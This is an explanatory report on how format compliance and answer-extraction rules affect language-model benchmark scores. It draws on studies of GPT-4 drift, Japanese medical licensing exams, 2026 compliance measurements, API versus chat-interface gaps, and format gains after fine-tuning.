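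The prompts for both tasks told the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly didn't. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 3.9 on the prime questions, about the length of "[No]", and from 2,164 to 10 on the happy number questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this for the primes. The same version added text to its code when told to give only code, so the change was not simply toward longer or shorter replies.

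Skipping the steps probably explains much of the June version's lower accuracy. In March, asking for steps raised GPT-4's score by 24.4 points on the prime-number questions and 56.6 points on the happy-number questions. In June, the same request added only 0.1 and 3.2 points. These results don't show whether the June version had lost the ability to do the calculations or could still have done them with a different prompt.

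GPT-3.5 had a different problem in March. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, it wrote "[No]" first and then reasoned to the correct conclusion that the number is prime. It got no credit because its bracketed answer was wrong. The June version reasoned first and then wrote "[Yes]".

The March reply contradicts itself, so an extractor could reasonably return "no" from the brackets or "prime" from the last sentence. The model also can't use later reasoning to change an answer it has already given. Some of GPT-3.5's 26.6-point gain between March and June may therefore come from putting the answer last. The paper describes answering "No" first as a tendency but doesn't report how often it affected the score.

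### The US medical exam

The changes were smaller on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The prompt included instructions to think step by step and then write "The answer is" with an option letter. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June according to the paper's text, or 82.1% according to its chart.

GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers differed between versions. At least 4% of all its answers must have gone from right to wrong, and at most about 4% can have gone from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5, 27.9% of the answers differed, while accuracy changed by no more than a point.

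Some of these changes may be random. When the researchers gave the opinion survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. They don't report a similar check for the medical questions, so how much of the 12.2% came from the new version is unknown.

The form of the replies doesn't obviously explain GPT-4's lower score here. Its replies averaged about 58 characters in both months, enough for little more than the requested sentence and the text of the chosen option, so neither version can have written out its reasoning very often.

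### What changed inside the models

People outside OpenAI could only guess why the versions differed. Zou told Fortune (2023) that tuning a model to do better on some tasks can make it worse on others. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data after March might have contained fewer primes, which would change the model's default answer. OpenAI declined to comment on the study for that article, but had acknowledged in a blog post that some tasks might get worse even though most measures had improved.

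Narayanan and Kapoor noted that software built on a model can break when the model's replies change, and that knowing the capability still exists is little comfort to users. But they objected to treating such a break as proof that the model had become less able. To tell a change in behavior from a loss of capability, a researcher needs to save the replies and score them both as written and after carefully extracting the answers.

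### Asking again on Japan's medical exam

*Accuracy of ChatGPT on Medical Questions in the National Medical Licensing Examination* (Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on Japan's February 2022 exam. Physicians, rather than a program, read the replies. The researchers removed questions with images or tables and a few that the exam's organizers had not scored, which left 292 of 400. They tested GPT-3.5 in January 2023 and GPT-4 in March, starting a new chat for each question.

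Two physicians judged each reply, and a third settled any disagreements. On the first attempt, GPT-4 answered 227 questions correctly and 47 incorrectly, and gave no usable answer to the other 18. GPT-3.5 answered 102 correctly and 143 incorrectly, and gave no usable answer to the other 47.

GPT-4 chose too many options in 15 of its 18 unusable replies and none in the other three. GPT-3.5 more often chose none, doing so in 34 unusable replies and choosing too many in 13.

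The researchers first entered the questions and options as they appeared in the exam, without an answer-only instruction. The models had to work out from the question that they should pick a single option, so their unusable first replies were not failures to obey such an instruction. The researchers added a phrase such as "choose one" only when they asked again after an unusable reply.

GPT-3.5 had trouble with 22 questions because of how the researchers had arranged the prompt. Some clinical cases in the exam have several questions attached, and GPT-3.5 often failed to answer them properly when they were entered together. The researchers got answers by entering them separately in the same chat. GPT-4 could handle several questions at once, so the models did differ in this respect, but the difference is weak evidence of how much medical knowledge GPT-3.5 had.

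After the second attempt, GPT-4 had 237 correct answers and GPT-3.5 had 125. The table compares these counts with the scores from marking the unusable replies wrong or replacing them with random guesses among five options.

| Treatment of unusable replies | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark wrong | 227 (77.7%) | 102 (34.9%) | 42.8 |
| Guess among five options | 230.6 (79.0%) | 111.4 (38.2%) | 40.8 |
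| Ask again | 237 (81.2%) | 125 (42.8%) | 38.4 |

The paper reports GPT-4's final score as 81.5%, but 237 out of 292 is 81.2%. The percentage is probably wrong, since the correct answers across the paper's categories also add up to 237.

Asking again narrowed the gap between the models from 125 questions to 112. It did not change which model scored higher or whether GPT-4 reached the exam's overall passing standard of 72%. But the improvement measured between OpenAI's models depends on how the unusable replies are handled.

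The second attempts also help check the assumption that unparsed replies are as likely as others to contain a right answer. GPT-4 was right on 83% of the questions where its first reply was usable, but on only 10 of the 18 (56%) it had to answer again. GPT-3.5 was right on 42% of the first group and 23 of 47 (49%) in the second. GPT-4's unusable replies seem to have come from questions that were hard for it, which fits its tendency to choose several options, while GPT-3.5's seem to have had more to do with the format.

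However, a model that chose no option at first may have worked out or guessed the answer only when asked again, so its second reply does not show that the first contained an answer. Even random guesses at the second prompt would have added about 4 correct answers for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5. The 47 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and the 143 that GPT-3.5 got wrong were not asked again.

Asking ChatGPT a question again can raise its score considerably. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies, two of which asked ChatGPT again about questions it had got wrong. With prompts such as "Could you double-check the answer?", it corrected up to 88.9% of them in one study and 84% in the other. Those prompts hinted that the first answer was wrong, which "choose one" does not, so asking again probably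 had a smaller effect in the Japanese study. The researchers could have measured that effect by also adding "choose one" to some of the questions that already had usable replies and asking them again.

An explanation doesn't necessarily make an answer hard to find. GPT-4 added extra medical information on 255 questions and GPT-3.5 on only 94, yet GPT-4 gave far fewer unusable replies. Physicians could find the answers despite the explanations, but a simple answer-extraction program might not have.

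In a second study of Japan's exam, *Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Japanese Medical Licensing Examination* (2023), Takagi, Watari and colleagues gave the instruction at the start. They used 254 questions from the following year's exam and told the models to select one option unless the question specified otherwise. They marked replies wrong if they were ambiguous or gave too many options, and did not describe any second attempts. GPT-4 scored 79.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 50.8%, a gap of 29.1 points.

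GPT-4 scored close to its first-attempt score in the earlier study, while GPT-3.5 scored about 16 points above its own. A clear instruction may have helped the weaker model more, but the exams were different, and the second study tested GPT-3.5 about six weeks later. The review found a similar pattern across countries. GPT-3.5 averaged 68% accuracy with an introductory prompt and 54% without one, while GPT-4 averaged 85% with one and 79% without. Most of those prompts described the task or gave the model a role, such as an experienced clinician, so the results are only indirect evidence about instructions on the form of the answer.

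## How recent models comply, by model, language and route of access

Several 2026 studies recorded how often models replied in the requested format. Most asked for something other than a bare letter, such as a letter inside a tag, a set phrase after some reasoning, or a list in JSON. They are therefore indirect evidence about answer-only instructions, but they cover many more models than the 2023 comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

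### A letter inside a tag

In INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues allowed no other text on the line with the answer tag. This resembles an answer-only instruction but applies to only one line of the reply, so a model can write a long explanation elsewhere and still comply.

The softer scorer tries its five patterns in order and uses the first that matches. The table shows how the strict and softer scorers grade possible replies to the planet question, whose correct answer is B.

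| Reply | Stage that catches it | Strict scorer | Softer scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B" inside the tag | 1. Tag with a letter | Right | Right |
| "B. Mercury" inside the tag | 2. Tag with a letter and text | Wrong | Right |
| B | 3. Bare letter | Wrong | Right |
| B. Mercury is closest to the Sun. | 4. Letter, punctuation and text | Wrong | Right |
| I think the answer is B. | 5. "Answer is" and a letter | Wrong | Right |
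| Mercury | None | Wrong | Wrong |

The strict scorer gives no credit for a bare "B", though that would be a perfect reply to an answer-only instruction. Each question also ended with the cue "Answer:", which encourages a bare letter. A model that wrote one did not follow the instruction about the tag but arguably followed the cue.

A chart in the paper's appendix groups each model's replies by the stage that caught them and orders the models by how often they wrote the tag correctly. It combines questions in their original languages with their English translations, so it can't show whether a model omits the tag more often in Yoruba than in English.

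On questions whose answers don't depend on the region, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8% in English and 37.5% in the original languages. The obvious explanation is that the model understands those languages less well, but its score would also fall if fewer of its replies could be parsed. If unparsed replies score zero and accuracy among parsed replies stays the same, the parse rate in the original languages would have to be about 30% lower than in English to explain the whole drop. That would be a large gap, though regular expressions failed on nearly half of a smaller Llama model's replies to MMLU-Pro. A smaller gap could explain part of the drop.

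Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to the prompt template may be one reason for differences between English and the original languages. The softer scorer may also work less well outside English. Its fifth pattern looks for a phrase like "answer is", which a model replying in Swahili might not write. A model replying in Russian might use the Cyrillic letter А, which looks the same as the Latin A but is encoded as a different character.

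Very low scores are just as hard to interpret. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across the 91 languages but scored only 23.3% on 993 questions in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. Guessing would give 25%. The model may be unable to answer the questions, the answer key may contain errors, or the scorer may have missed many replies. Parse rates for each language would help distinguish these explanations.

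### A set phrase after the reasoning

*ABCD* gives exact rates for 13 open models, all tested in English. The prompt told the models to think step by step and finish with "the answer is" and the full text of the chosen option, without its letter. The extractor looked first for "answer is" followed by any text, then for "Answer:", then for the exact text of an option. If all three failed, it took the last sentence of the reply. The table shows how often each step produced the answer for seven of the models on MMLU-Pro.

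| Model | "Answer is" | "Answer:" | Option text | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 17.1% |

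Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the two DeepSeek models wrote the phrase in less than 95% of their replies. The paper's text gives about 70 to 80% for the DeepSeek models, but its table gives 83.8% for one of them.

The researchers read the DeepSeek models' failed replies and found mostly trivial formatting errors, such as missing spaces. A person can easily read "the answer isMercury", but a pattern that requires a space after "is" doesn't match it. The rates therefore understate how often these models tried to follow the instruction.

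The rates could also be too high for other models. The first pattern accepts any text after "answer is", so a reply that ends with "the answer is B" passes even though the prompt ruled out letters. The prompt also included worked examples. Ministral-3-8B-Base, which has had no chat training, wrote the phrase in 97.3% of its replies, probably by copying them. INCLUDE-2.0 gave its models only the instruction, without examples.

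The extractor in *ABCD* parsed almost every reply, because its last step accepts any final sentence. It failed completely only once across all the models and orderings of the options, so the random guess that MMLU-Pro uses as a fallback was hardly ever needed. A high parse rate can therefore result from a permissive extractor as well as from a model that follows the instruction. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, for example, had a parse rate of nearly 100% but a compliance rate of 73%.

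The comparison between that model and Qwen3-8B is the most useful in the table, because the two have the same size and origin but their compliance differs by 26 points. DeepSeek made its model by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by the much larger R1. Training after the base version must account for most of the difference. Reasoning in itself can't be the cause, since Nemotron-Cascade-8B is also a reasoning model and had the highest compliance rate of all.

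Size made little difference here. Gemma 3 12B used the phrase slightly more often than Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B tied at 98.6%, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct was a little lower, at 95.6%.

### JSON, size and family

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, reached a different conclusion about size. They had five models extract details such as sample sizes, countries and statistical results from 52 scientific articles in five fields. The models had to return only a JSON object with a list under a specified key, usually "answers", though the task was not an exam.

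The researchers ran every question in two ways. The model either received all the articles in a field at once, or received them one at a time and then combined the results. An output counted as broken if it lacked a well-formed, non-empty list under the right key.

| Model | Broken, one article at a time | Broken, all articles at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (229B) | 3.1% | 2.1% |
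| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.4% | 16.9% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that compliance improves sharply with size within a family. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two Qwen models. The larger one uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token (the "A10B" in its full name), so the two models do similar amounts of computation per token. Size alone doesn't determine compliance across families, since Gemma 4 has about a quarter as many parameters as the larger Qwen model and never broke the format.

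The kind of error matters more than the total number of broken outputs. With one article at a time, all 162 of the larger Qwen model's broken outputs and 240 of the smaller model's 255 were JSON with the wrong key, such as "result" or "data". With all the articles at once, only one output had a wrong key, from the larger model, and nearly all of both models' broken outputs were empty lists under the right key. An empty list is arguably a compliant reply with a wrong answer, because it follows the format.

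The same 9B model got the key wrong in about 62% of outputs in one setting and in none in the other, so the difference must come from the prompts or the steps around them. A single compliance rate for a model can hide a difference this large.

The 390 outputs behind each open model's percentage also amount to fewer than 390 separate tests. The paper describes them as pairs of an article and a question, but 390 is exactly 26 questions times five fields times three runs, so each output probably combines the results for a whole field. The three runs used a temperature of 0, which makes repeated outputs similar, so a model that used the wrong key once probably used it again.

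The broken outputs did not mean that the model had extracted information poorly. Tan and colleagues repaired the format, partly by program and partly with a language model, before calculating F1, a score that combines the share of extracted information that was correct with the share of correct information that was extracted. When asked for each study's population, one article at a time, Qwen 3.5 122B had the best F1 of the five models, at 55.8%, and Gemma 4, whose formatting was perfect, had the worst, at 28.5%. Gemma 4 did better than Qwen on other questions. A program that read only the requested key would have missed many of Qwen's good answers.

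The two studies suggest that a model's family and later training predict compliance better than its number of parameters. But neither shows that a family will behave the same way with every format. Qwen3 models almost always wrote the closing phrase in *ABCD*, while the newer Qwen 3.5 models often chose the wrong JSON key. The models, prompts and tasks differed, so the contrast doesn't show that Qwen became less compliant between versions.

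### Compressed copies and new versions

People who run open models on their own computers often use compressed copies. Pruning removes some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and quantization stores the weights less precisely. Either can make a model worse at following a format.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, tested eight models on 16 tasks with short answers, using four formats: choosing among given answers, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON, and writing it twice in a template. They also damaged the models in random ways, for example by adding noise to the weights.

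They found that an exponential curve fitted the decline fairly well. If a task's score above chance starts at 1, the share left after damage of strength h is

share left = e^(−n × h)

where n measures how fragile the task is in that format. Under compression, the median n was 1.4 times as large for a bare answer as for choosing, 2.1 times as large for JSON and 6.5 times as large for the template with two copies. If compression left 80% of a model's ability to choose the right answer, these ratios would leave about 73% for a bare answer, 63% for JSON and 23% for the template.

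Most of the extra loss in the template came from replies that didn't follow its format. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the replies scored as errors in the template broke the required format, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Only 0.2% of the errors in bare answers were format errors. When a model failed an item in the template, it answered the same item correctly 69% of the time when giving a bare answer.

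These results suggest that a request for a bare answer is one of the safer formats for a compressed model. But the percentages are shares of wrong replies, so they don't show how often a compressed chat model adds an explanation when told not to. Length alone also doesn't explain which formats fail first. The JSON template had more tokens that the model had to reproduce exactly, yet it held up better than writing the answer twice, and Wang and Bagci could not explain why.

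None of these 2026 studies reports an answer-only compliance rate for successive versions of one model, as the 2023 study of GPT-4 did for its bracketed answers and code. None reports one for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google either. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a version comparison. It tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant on the same questions from HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a scene. The prompt asked for a single letter. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.7%, but accuracy alone can't show whether the newer version obeyed the instruction less often.

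### The API and the chat interface

In that study, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the API, which researchers usually use for exams, with the chat websites that most people use. From March to May 2026, they sent identical prompts through both to seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks and repeated each question five times.

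To compare the API and the website fairly, the researchers started a new chat for each question, with memory and personalization off. They turned off tools such as web search. Gemini had no such setting, so they asked it not to search. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, removed formatting and labels from the website's replies, and used the same extractor for both.

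All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The average gap per system ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The largest gaps were on AITA, where the API lead averaged 11.9 points. AITA uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly, and measures whether a model sides with the poster even when the roles are reversed, so it does not test knowledge. Across the other eight benchmarks, the average lead was about 2.4 points.

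Even if the chat websites produced longer or more decorated replies, the extractor could read nearly all of them. It failed on only 71 of the 102,048 replies from both routes, or 0.07%, and the researchers excluded those replies instead of marking them wrong. If all 71 had come from the websites and had counted as wrong, they would have lowered the websites' overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points. The rates for each system and benchmark imply that the failures were split almost evenly between the two routes.

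The individual results show the same pattern. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two ways to fill a blank, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% through the website, although the extractor parsed every reply. The highest share of unparsed replies was 2%, for GPT-5.3 Instant's website replies on BBQ, a test of social bias, yet the model scored higher through the website (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%).

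The program could also have misread some replies, which wouldn't lower the parse rate. The study's first author checked 1,280 replies that the program had marked wrong or couldn't read, taken from the worst run for each system, benchmark and route. The program had made a mistake on 17 of them, and on none of the 199 from WinoGrande. About one in six website replies was marked wrong, so correcting errors at that rate would raise the website score by only about 0.2 points. The check did not cover replies marked right, but replies wrongly marked right would have to be far more common through the API to produce the gap.

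The extractor could parse so many replies because it used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the chosen option and accepted answers in words as well as letters. The 99.9% is therefore the share of replies it could parse, not the share that followed an answer-only instruction. Only the HellaSwag prompts included such an instruction. The extractor parsed every reply to those prompts from both routes, but it would have done so whether a model wrote "B" or three paragraphs ending in B. The API's lead on HellaSwag averaged 0.9 points, small enough to be due to chance.

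The form of the replies could still affect accuracy, even if the answers are extracted correctly. A model that reasons at length through the API but answers immediately on the website may make more mistakes on the website.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behavior through the API by adding system prompts that other people had published as those of the chat products. These prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and adding them did not close the gap between the websites and the API. Across the 45 combinations of system and benchmark tested, the published results imply an average gap, ignoring direction, of about 3.8 points without the system prompt and 4.2 with it. The paper's summary gives 6.5 and 6.4.

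Adding the system prompt had a large effect in one case that involved the answer-only instruction. GPT-5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the model scored 91.3% on the real website. The published extraction rates cover only the plain API and the websites, so it isn't clear whether the system prompt made the model choose worse answers or write replies that were harder to read. Hidden instructions can evidently change an exam score a great deal, but this prompt did not reproduce the website's result well.

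Changing the temperature and similar settings made no significant difference in any of eight tests. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight. These tests used only BBQ and HellaSwag, so they don't rule out reasoning settings as the cause of the 19-point gap on WinoGrande.

The simplest remaining explanation is that the websites and the API did not always run the same model. The researchers matched models by name and documentation, but companies don't reveal exactly which version produces each reply on their websites. Undisclosed instructions or filters could also contribute.

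The route of access can change which model looks better. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but trailed it by 88.3% to 89.0% on the website. The website gap is too small to show that Haiku is better there, but Sonnet's five-point lead disappeared. The extractor read every reply, so unread replies don't explain the change.

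## How answer extraction goes wrong

Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract answers. Regular expressions take less compute and always give the same result for the same reply, but they match only the wordings their writers anticipated.

The same study kept some regular expressions as a backup. One of them accepts any letter, in upper or lower case, that follows the word "answer" and a space or colon, even if the letter begins a longer word. As printed, it would return B for "Answer: blood" and I for "The answer is B". The answer extracted by the language model normally replaced the pattern's, so the flaw probably had little effect on the scores.

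### Eight errors and two patterns

The table below shows what two patterns extract from eight invented replies. The strict pattern, `answer is ([A-D])\b`, matches a single capital letter directly after the words "answer is", and the program keeps the first match. The loose pattern, `\b([A-D])\b`, matches any standalone A, B, C or D, like the simple extractor in the first section, but the program keeps the last match instead of the first. The parentheses mark the part of the match that the program returns.

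Seven of the replies answer the planet question, in which A is Venus, B is Mercury, C is Mars and D is Earth. The reply about a false statement answers "Which statement is NOT correct?" The right answer to both is B.

| Source of error | Reply | Stated answer | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected wording | I'd go with B. | B | nothing | B |
| The article "A" | B. A year there lasts only 88 days. | B | nothing | A |
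| A changed answer | The answer is A. Wait, Mercury is closer to the Sun, so B. | B | A | B |
| A rejected option | The answer is B, not D. | B | B | D |
| An option discussed as true | B is false, while D is correct. | B | nothing | D |
| Formatting marks | `The answer is **B**.` | B | nothing | B |
| Text instead of a letter | The answer is Mercury. | B | nothing | nothing |
| A reply that hit the token cap | Earth (D) needs 365 days. Venus (A) needs 225 and | none | nothing | A |

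The strict pattern gets one reply right, misreads one and leaves six unparsed. The loose pattern gets three right, misreads four and leaves one unparsed. If unparsed replies count as wrong, the loose pattern raises the score from 12.5% to 37.5%, but it also records four answers that the model never gave. A researcher who checks only the share of parsed replies would see an improvement from two in eight to seven in eight. These replies are invented, so they don't show how common each error is in practice.

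A small change to a pattern can fix one error and introduce another. The loose pattern would miss a lower-case "b", but if it ignored case, it would count every article "a" as an answer. It matches a letter inside `**B**` or the LaTeX command `\boxed{B}`, but not inside `__B__`, another way to write bold in Markdown, because regular expressions treat the underscore as part of a word.

### First letter, last letter or only letter

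If the loose pattern kept the first match instead of the last, it would get five of the eight replies right, but it would still fail on the changed answer and the unfinished reply. Keeping the first letter works well for models that answer and then explain, and keeping the last works well for models that reason first. One model that reasons first scored 9.5 points higher on MMAD when the extractor kept the last letter.

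*SLMJury* (2026) uses a loose extractor that scans from the end of the reply, so that the model's final choice overrides its earlier deliberation. It looks first for a boxed letter, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and eventually for the last letter from A to D. If it finds no letter, it converts a digit from 1 to 4 into an option, so a reply that says Mars has 2 moons could be recorded as B.

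*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) falls back on the first isolated letter in the last sentence and marks the reply wrong if there is none. That rule would return A for "B. A year there lasts only 88 days." The paper reports a manual check of 200 random replies, in which the extractor was right on 197 (98.5%). This suggests the extractor is accurate on average, but the study covered 31 models, so the sample had only about six replies per model and could easily have missed a model whose replies the extractor often misread.

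A more cautious rule accepts weak evidence only when it is unambiguous. For MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) first searches for a letter near the word "answer". It then looks for letters next to braces or bold marks, but accepts one only if there is exactly one match. Adding the same condition to the loose pattern above would give two right answers, no misread replies and six unparsed ones. It can still misread a reply such as "A year on Mercury is the shortest", where the only standalone letter is the wrong one.

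### Five rules for five reasoning models

The choice of extraction rule can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with five extraction rules. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two were 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had built on Llama and Qwen3. The researchers capped replies at 4,096 tokens and counted a reply as wrong if the rule could not extract an answer from it.

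The table shows the scores of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on MMLU-Pro and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Rule | What it searches for in a multiple-choice reply | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | A set phrase, such as "The answer is" | 15.3% | 3.3% |
| flexible-extract | An option letter in parentheses | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| instructed-format | An "answer" field that the prompt asks for | 52.6% | 93.5% |
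| answer-is-correct | Many phrases, such as "B is the answer" | 68.4% | 89.6% |
| last-extract | The last capital letter that stands alone | 66.8% | not used |

The instructed-format rule was used with a different prompt, which asked the model to put its choice in an answer field, so its scores reflect changes to both the prompt and the extractor. Excluding this rule, the range on GSM8K is still wide, from 3.3% to 89.6%, and the range on MMLU-Pro is unchanged.

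The printed patterns help explain the low scores. The strict rule for multiple-choice questions matches "The answer is" only with a capital T, and it returns everything after that phrase except the last character on the line. It works on "The answer is B." but returns an empty string if the model leaves out the full stop. The last-extract pattern matches a letter only if there is another character on each side of it, so it would find nothing in a bare "B", even though that reply follows an answer-only instruction perfectly.

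These patterns accept only the letters A to D, although most MMLU-Pro questions have options up to J. Jo and colleagues must have extended at least some of the patterns for that exam, because a rule limited to A to D could not have produced a score of 68.4% if the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. The flexible rule gave all three Qwen3 models about 47%, which suggests that the rule limited their scores more than their knowledge did.

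None of the five rules was the best available for MMLU-Pro. The rule built into lm-evaluation-harness gave Qwen3-32B 72.1%. A public leaderboard listed the model at 79.8%, but Jo and colleagues got only 63.0% with the leaderboard's extraction rules. Their prompts were different, so the extractor is not the only possible reason for the gap.

The choice of rule also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU, the strict rule put Qwen3-8B first, followed by the 32B and 14B versions. The answer-is-correct rule put the 14B model first and the 8B model third, and it reversed the order of the two DeepSeek models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-32B under the instructed format (59.5% to 52.6%) but lower under answer-is-correct (65.2% to 68.4%).

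Jo and colleagues find a ranking more believable when larger models win. That expectation is reasonable, but it can't show which extractor is right. When each model had its best rule on MMLU, Qwen3-14B scored 83.8% and the other two Qwen3 models scored 82.1%, so the order depended on a difference of 1.7 points. Reading the replies gives better evidence, as does asking a model to extract the answer, which is the idea behind both Jo and colleagues' Answer Regeneration and the trained extractor xFinder.

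One reply from Qwen3-32B caused several of the errors. The model gave its final answer as the text of an option, inside LaTeX commands. The strict rule found nothing, and the answer-is-correct rule took an answer from the reasoning instead of the conclusion. The last-extract rule returned C, the unit of measurement in the option's text.

The trade-off between strict and loose rules shows up in real data, in replies that ran out of tokens. Depending on the model, 2.8% to 6.8% of MMLU replies were cut off before the reasoning ended. For Qwen3-14B, the best rule searched for phrases. It found no answer in 43.6% of these replies and extracted a wrong answer from 22.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule took the last letter. It found no answer in only 4.4% but extracted a wrong answer from 53.6%. When the rules returned an answer, it was right about 60% of the time for the 14B model and 44% for the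 8B model. The models also differ, so the rules may not explain all of the gap.

Jo and colleagues also point out that rules built to find the "correct" option fail on questions that ask for the incorrect one. They don't report how often this happened. An exam with many such questions would need its own check.

### A random answer as the last resort

When both of its extraction patterns fail, *MMLU-Pro* picks an option at random, so every reply receives an answer. The exam's questions have 9.47 options on average (83% have ten and the rest have fewer), so a random choice earns about 0.11 points per unparsed reply.

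That credit matters mainly for models that often ignore the format. If the parser failed on nearly half of a model's replies, as it did with the small Llama model in the first section, random choices would add about 5 points to the model's score without any evidence that it knew more.

The published code seems to guess less often than the paper implies. *ABCD* quotes a third pattern from the code, which the program tries before it picks an option at random. The pattern takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so "I think it's Mercury" counts as a choice of option I. That letter has nothing to do with the model's answer, so it should be right about as often as a random guess. But the program records it as a parsed reply, which hides the failed extraction.

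The first pattern has a similar problem. In the version that *ABCD* quotes, it accepts a letter from A to J after "answer is" without checking that the word ends there, so "The answer is Earth" would become option E. The random rule can't help with such a reply because the program never reaches that rule.

### When a new format looks like a new skill

Extraction errors distort a comparison most when they affect one side more than the other. This can easily happen when researchers test a model before and after fine-tuning, because the training examples may teach it the format the extractor can parse.

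Strozzi (2026) gives an extreme example in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*. Strozzi fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on 353 worked solutions, each ending with a line that began "ANSWER:", and then tested them on 200 reasoning tasks about subjects such as logical fallacies and spatial relations. A program marked 167 of the tasks by searching for the answer line, and a language model marked the other 33.

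Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200. Strozzi spot-checked the replies and found some that reasoned correctly to the right answer but left out the answer line. When a language model marked all 200 tasks, the score before fine-tuning was 85%.

| Scoring method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line for 167 tasks, language model for 33 | 0% | 83.5% | 83.5 points |
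| Language model for all tasks | 85% | 92% | 7 points |

Most of the gain in the first row disappears in the second, so the first row alone doesn't show that 353 examples taught the model to reason. GPT-5.4, a judge from a different company, gave the same 85% and 92%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's leniency.

The missing line can't fully explain the 0% score, however. It should not have affected the 33 tasks that a language model had marked from the start, and the paper doesn't explain why the 4B model failed those too. The 0.8B and 2B versions scored 62.5% and 68.5% under the same scoring before fine-tuning, so they must have written the line fairly often. The 4B run may have had another fault. The 4B model also wrote new replies for the second scoring, so the 0% and 85% scores are for different replies.

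A second comparison in the study avoids that problem, because Strozzi rescored existing replies. With a written procedure in the prompt, the fine-tuned 2B model beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 82.5% to 80.0% under the original scoring. When a language model marked every task, Haiku won 98.5% to 91.5%. Haiku had not been trained on the answer line, and the original scoring had lowered its result by 18.5 points.

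Lyu (2026) measured the same effect more systematically in *Same Answer, New Box*. Developers often train models on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, then report that the models have also improved on other subjects. Lyu collected replies to multiple-choice exams from released models from before and after such training, and scored each reply with several extractors.

In one example, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model ended with `\boxed{B}`. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks only the second correct. The table shows how much the trained model appeared to gain under each extractor on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam.

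| Where the extractor finds the answer | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement (Lyu's extractor) | 9.8 points |
| In a box, then as a letter in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's extractor) | 1.0 point |
| On a line with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The gain was 30.6 points with a public extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's own. Lyu calls the difference the format gain, which here is 20.8 points, or 68% of the apparent gain. The real share may be higher, because Lyu's extractor missed answers from the original model that Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found.

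Across three exams and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies. The explanation is that more replies contained a box after training. Among replies with an answer that Lyu's extractor could read, the proportion with a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3%.

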